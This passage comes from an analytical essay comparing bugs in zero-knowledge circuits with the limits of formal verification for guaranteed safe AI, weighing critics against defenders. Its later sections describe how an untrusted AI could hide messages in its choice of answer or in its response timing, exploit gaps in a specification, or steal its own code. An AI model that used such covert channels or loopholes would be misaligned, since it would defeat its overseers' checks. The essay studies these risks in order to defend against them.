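| Between specification and implementation | Orchard's base point; Tornado Cash's hash function; RISC Zero's remainder; the incomplete hashes in Solana's program and OtterSec's six systems; Dusk's unchecked selectors | Trying to prove that the deployed code meets the written requirement |
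| Between model and reality | The attack on GKR; the unfinished setups at Veil Cash and Foom | Checking whether the theorem's assumptions hold in the deployed system |

Some of these placements are debatable. Veil Cash and Foom also departed from a published procedure, so they could go in the second row. The Bulletproofs and Zcash papers gave programmers wrong instructions, but cryptographers could have checked those instructions against an exact definition of soundness. StealthDrop is the only deployed application in the table whose designers could check their design against nothing more exact than their own intention.

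The second row is the longest, and it supports formal verification. A safety verifier checks a system against its specification, which nobody had done for the systems in that row. Orchard is therefore evidence that proofs are useful. The first row supports the argument about AI, but it contains few cases, and two of them are errors in research papers.

The record also doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many circuits people have written. About 70% of the audit reports that Chaliasos and colleagues read described a flaw specific to zero-knowledge proofs. But one report may cover dozens of components, and the researchers warn that public reports may overrepresent the flaws that auditors commonly detect. In the zkFuzz comparison, five tools together found 88 bugs in 452 circuits, or fewer than one per five circuits. That count leaves out any bug that every tool missed, and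 the comparison covers only Circom. Omissions are common enough to plan for, but these numbers don't establish that most circuits are broken or how likely a given AI specification is to be incomplete.

### Vague aims and cautious rules

Better evidence for the third premise comes from outside cryptography. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the goals that developers give AI systems with contracts. An ideal contract would specify what each party must do in every possible state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have long studied why people fail to write such contracts, and the paper argues that misspecified AI goals are just as unavoidable.

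People can rely on incomplete contracts because courts and customs help settle what the text leaves open. A circuit has no such support, since the proof verifier accepts whatever satisfies the equations. A safety verifier would likewise accept whatever satisfies its specification. The paper proposes research on AI that could fill gaps the way people do, but somebody would then have to verify that ability, which is at least as hard to specify as the original goal.

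Evidence about today's AI agents supports the same conclusion. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications are usually syntactically correct but often have the wrong meaning. The survey warns that verification based on these translations may give false assurance.

One difference favours AI, however. A payment circuit has to accept every valid payment as well as reject every invalid one, because users would abandon a system that rejected a tenth of their honest payments. A safety rule can forbid many harmless cases along with the harmful ones. If the pump's engineers had limited it to 2 mg an hour, it could never have delivered more than 48 mg in a day, so it would have stayed within the doctors' daily limit of 60 mg even though nobody had written that limit down.

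Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on this kind of caution. For each use, she would specify which states a system must avoid, rather than everything people value, and she would treat the system's performance separately.

A cautious rule helps only with omitted requirements that would restrict the system in the same direction. Lowering the maximum dose protects against every kind of overdose but makes it more likely that a patient in severe pain gets too little. Even when a rule blocks unsafe actions, an agent that can't take the forbidden step may fail at its task or leave it half done. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a "verifier tax", found in one study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools. Blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. Developers under commercial pressure will want to relax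 such rules, much as circuit programmers leave out range checks to save proving time.

### Malicious provers and capable optimisers

The fourth premise is less certain for AI than for circuits. A proof system has to withstand every prover, including programs nobody has thought of yet, whereas a safety proof usually concerns one system that its developers chose and trained. A hole in the safety specification does harm only if that system reaches it.

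Some blockchain operators limit their exposure in a similar way, by accepting proofs only from approved provers. Chaliasos and colleagues note that this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an approved prover could still exploit a flaw. Nethermind's objection to Scroll, that a system with a trusted prover would need no constraints at all, also applies to AI. Developers who rely on their system's good intentions to keep it from exploiting gaps in a specification are relying on something the proof did not establish.

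In one version of guaranteed safe AI, the difference almost disappears. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes it in a comment under Ammann's essay. A complex AI can run any computation, but it has to submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification. A simple "gatekeeper" allows the action only if the proof is valid. The gatekeeper is like a proof verifier dealing with an untrusted prover. It has to withstand anything the AI might submit, and a condition missing from the specification is as dangerous as a constraint missing from a circuit.

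An untrusted AI might also hide a message or some other unwanted effect in its choice between several correct answers. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit, whereas a choice among eight acceptable answers could convey three. This requirement corresponds to determinism in circuits and has the same limitation. The circuit that let people spend money they didn't have was deterministic, and a unique answer to a badly specified question can still be harmful. Many useful tasks also have no unique answer. For those, Ammann would limit how much information the choice can carry, though one commenter points out that the AI could still signal through how long it takes to reply.

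Whether an optimiser finds a hole also depends on its ability. As far as anyone knows, nobody found the missing constraint in Orchard for four years. Hornby then found it using a new AI model, within about a day of the model's release. Omohundro expects powerful AI systems to find and exploit every weakness, and concludes that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. That is a good argument against relying on tests alone. The same expectation is also a reason to distrust incomplete specifications, because a more capable system is more likely to find whatever the specification fails to rule out.

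The last difference is whether there is time to correct mistakes. ZODL replaced Orchard's circuit within four days of Hornby's report. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told 80,000 Hours that AI is unlike aircraft, which designers can rework after a crash. If a superintelligent machine killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the design. This contrast applies to the most extreme systems. A hospital can withdraw a faulty pump, although that won't help the first patient it harmed, and nobody can patch Tornado Cash's contracts. Still, circuits usually become reliable through years of disclosed flaws and repairs, and that process may be unavailable where AI is most dangerous.

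### Two critics and the replies

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is mostly about the world model. Ammann quotes its discussion of the lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers proved that the lander's software would run as designed, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, and a defective transistor could still have made the software fail. Dickson expects that guarantees about AI will likewise hold only for simplified models, and at best for short periods. He does not expect provably safe DNA synthesisers, drones that provably never hurt anyone, or chatbots that provably never misinform.

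He also asks how anyone could tell that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. This problem already occurs with software, where it is much easier to solve. Succinct did not record which version of SP1 its first proofs covered, and the consultants who verified Orchard had translated the circuit by hand. In both cases engineers could later compare the code automatically. Nobody can compare every transistor on a chip with a diagram so easily. Ammann proposes combining proof certificates with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. This would help, but it would add the hardware's maker to the trusted computing base.

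Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that Dickson's standard is too strict. Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that the approach aims for an upper limit on the probability of failure, which need not be zero. Ammann adds that a model can be imprecise and still be correct. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. Guarantees that cover a short period can also be useful, if the system always stays in a state from which a simple backup can recover it.

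These replies answer the objection that world models must be exact, but they don't explain how anyone will know that the temperature stays below 50 degrees. If it can reach 60, the proof is still valid for the model, but the model doesn't match the real world. The attack on GKR exploited the same kind of assumption about a much simpler object than the physical world.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a testing library that he says about a million developers use. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and says each gap between them is a substantial difficulty. He supports using formal verification alongside other approaches but thinks some papers promise too much.

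His first objection is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools. Engineers could simplify the problem by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers, but he says the conclusions would then be irrelevant. Ammann largely agrees about the parameters, and Omohundro agrees for current systems. Both would check what the AI proposes to do rather than prove anything about its internal workings.

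His second objection is that a world model and a safety specification don't solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". People still have to be convinced that the model is accurate. He would rather spend the time listing concrete dangers and asking why each one would or wouldn't occur.

Moving a problem from the code to the specification can be worthwhile if the specification is easier to check. Reviewers looked at Orchard's code for four years without seeing the flaw. With a proof, they can concentrate on a short statement, such as the equation that ties an address to its viewing key, and on the assumptions behind it. For a robot in a home, the world model and the specification could be longer and harder to judge than the robot's program, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection is much stronger for the robot than for the circuit.

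The positions differ most clearly over DNA synthesisers. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want machines that prove each sequence safe for humans, which he thinks would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that they meant something simpler, a machine that provably makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board.

A list of approved sequences is safer than a list of forbidden ones when someone forgets an entry. Leaving a dangerous sequence off the forbidden list lets the machine make it, whereas leaving a harmless one off the approved list only stops the machine from making it, and a scientist complains. In circuit terms, the approved list turns a soundness fault into a completeness fault, which is less dangerous and easier to notice. The board can still approve something harmful by mistake, and every new sequence has to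 wait for the board.

Ammann outlines a more ambitious method for viruses. A model would check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and accept the virus only if none of them could help it enter a cell. She admits that this would also reject some useful gene therapies. The method answers one of Dickson's objections because it doesn't require simulating a whole human body, but the specification still has limits, since a virus that destroys wheat could pass the check.

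Omohundro's best general reply is that engineers can design systems to be verifiable rather than try to verify whatever already exists. Chip makers do this when they follow design rules that make a circuit's behaviour predictable. Experience with proof systems supports him on implementation errors. For instance, a design that automatically hashes everything the prover sends leaves less room for the omissions that OtterSec found.

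Good design can reduce how much engineers need to specify, though they still have to work out what people want. A program without a network connection, for example, needs no rule about which websites it may visit. But each such restriction removes something the system could have done, and general AI is valuable largely because it can do many different things.

Hatfield-Dodds returned to this point in a comment on Ammann's reply, complaining that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about current or near-future AI when they argue that guarantees are important. He conceded that different people often make the two arguments. This is still the most damaging of the criticisms, because a proof about a closed domain does not reduce the danger from a system that works outside it.

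He also calls the programme "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues was less than a year old and nobody had promised major projects so soon. Both sides have turned out to be partly right. Claude has since proved that hundreds of test programs for widely used libraries don't crash, and engineers have verified the Orchard circuit, so Omohundro was right to expect rapid progress on software. The ARIA-funded demonstrations outside software are at an earlier stage, and ARIA has turned to cybersecurity.

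Monitoring a system while it runs can be useful even when there is a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and a monitor can detect when it isn't. Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring, but goes too far in saying it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

### Theorems that rule out a general verifier

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that complete verification of advanced AI is mathematically impossible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) relies mainly on Rice's theorem (1953). Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

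No tool can tell, for every program, whether it will ever open a certain valve. For any program A that has no access to the valve, someone could write a program B that runs A and then opens the valve. B opens the valve if and only if A finishes, so a tool that could tell whether B opens the valve could also tell whether A finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

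Gumbau Mezquita extends this to AI that rewrites itself. No algorithm can determine in every case whether a safety property will still hold after the next change. A second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs verifying. The paper concludes that only a narrow system, one whose behaviour has stopped changing, can keep a safety certificate permanently.

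That conclusion is stronger than Rice's theorem supports. The theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, as they did for SP1's instructions and for the libraries that Claude verified. They could also require a self-modifying AI to prove that each change is safe before making it. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such designs but treats them as sacrifices, since the AI would have to wait for each check and give up safe actions whose proofs are too long. Even with those restrictions, the AI would not be narrow in the everyday sense of the word.

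*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) starts instead from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million sevens have low complexity, whereas a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. The paper argues that any fixed verifier that never certifies an unsafe case will fail to certify some safe ones, because those cases contain more information than its rules can capture. More computing power does not help. This failure is safer than the worst circuit bugs, because the verifier rejects some safe systems, whereas those bugs let false statements through.

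*What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) is closer to the problem of missing conditions. It uses information theory to argue that nobody can completely specify harm for any system "where harm is defined external to its specifications". Much of the conclusion is already in that condition, because a specification can't settle every case if what counts as harm depends on facts it doesn't contain. The result does not show how much a good specification would miss, or whether a cautious rule could cover the cases it missed.

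In a later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), Young adds that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. Deciding whether a circuit is underconstrained is also NP-complete, yet two consultants proved the soundness of Orchard's circuit in a week. The theorem is less useful than Young's proposed remedy, which is to enforce limits physically so that they hold whatever the software does, as when a nurse loads only one day's dose into the pump.

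These results do little to explain the circuit bugs, which have a different cause. A circuit works over a finite field, so a computer with enough time could try every combination of values. The zero test modulo 7 has three variables and only 343 combinations. Rice's theorem didn't prevent anyone from finding the missing constraint in the zero test or in Orchard. The theorems do rule out a single tool that correctly judges every possible AI. Dalrymple and colleagues don't need such a tool, since they would accept only systems that come with a proof.

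### Narrow systems and general AI

The third premise often fails for a narrow system. The specification of a lock, a compiler or a hash function can be short and exact, and engineers can test it on examples. They can also make it cautious, add a simple backup, and repair it after a mistake. The conclusion still holds, since StealthDrop was narrow too, but the remaining risk is small enough for people to search for it. They have good reason to check how the proof connects to the deployed system, because that is where Veil Cash and Foom failed.

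A system can have a narrow purpose and still lack an exact specification. The pump's purpose was narrow, but whether a dose is safe depends on the patient. A specification is harder to make exact when it has to describe more of the outside world.

The third and fourth premises are stronger for a general AI than for circuits, though mostly for reasons unrelated to circuits. People disagree about what harm is, situations arise that nobody foresaw, and a more capable system can reach more of those situations. Ammann accepts much of this. She considers guaranteed safe AI a poor fit for chatbots because language is too open a domain, and she does not claim that the approach could contain a system able to discover new physics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise says that formal verification gives a complete guarantee under its assumptions, but that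 current methods can't provide strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

A hypothetical example shows why a better safety verifier would not be enough. Suppose a proof limits the chance of violating the specification to 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that the specification omits something serious, and the AI would do the omitted harm in half of those cases. The omission adds a 5% risk. A perfect proof would reduce the total risk from at most 5.1% to 5%, while finding and fixing half of the likely omissions would reduce it to about 2.6%. Nobody knows the real figures for any general AI, and we can't infer them from the number of circuit bugs.

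Engineers can still prove properties of the computers on which a general AI runs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests verifying that an agent can operate only within approved systems, that access rules control what it can read and write, and that it can't send out more data than permitted. These properties are narrow, so the experience with circuits applies to them quite directly. Verifying them would make it harder for an AI to steal its own code or break into a power station, but it wouldn't prevent bad medical advice, which reaches the patient through a channel the specification is meant to allow.
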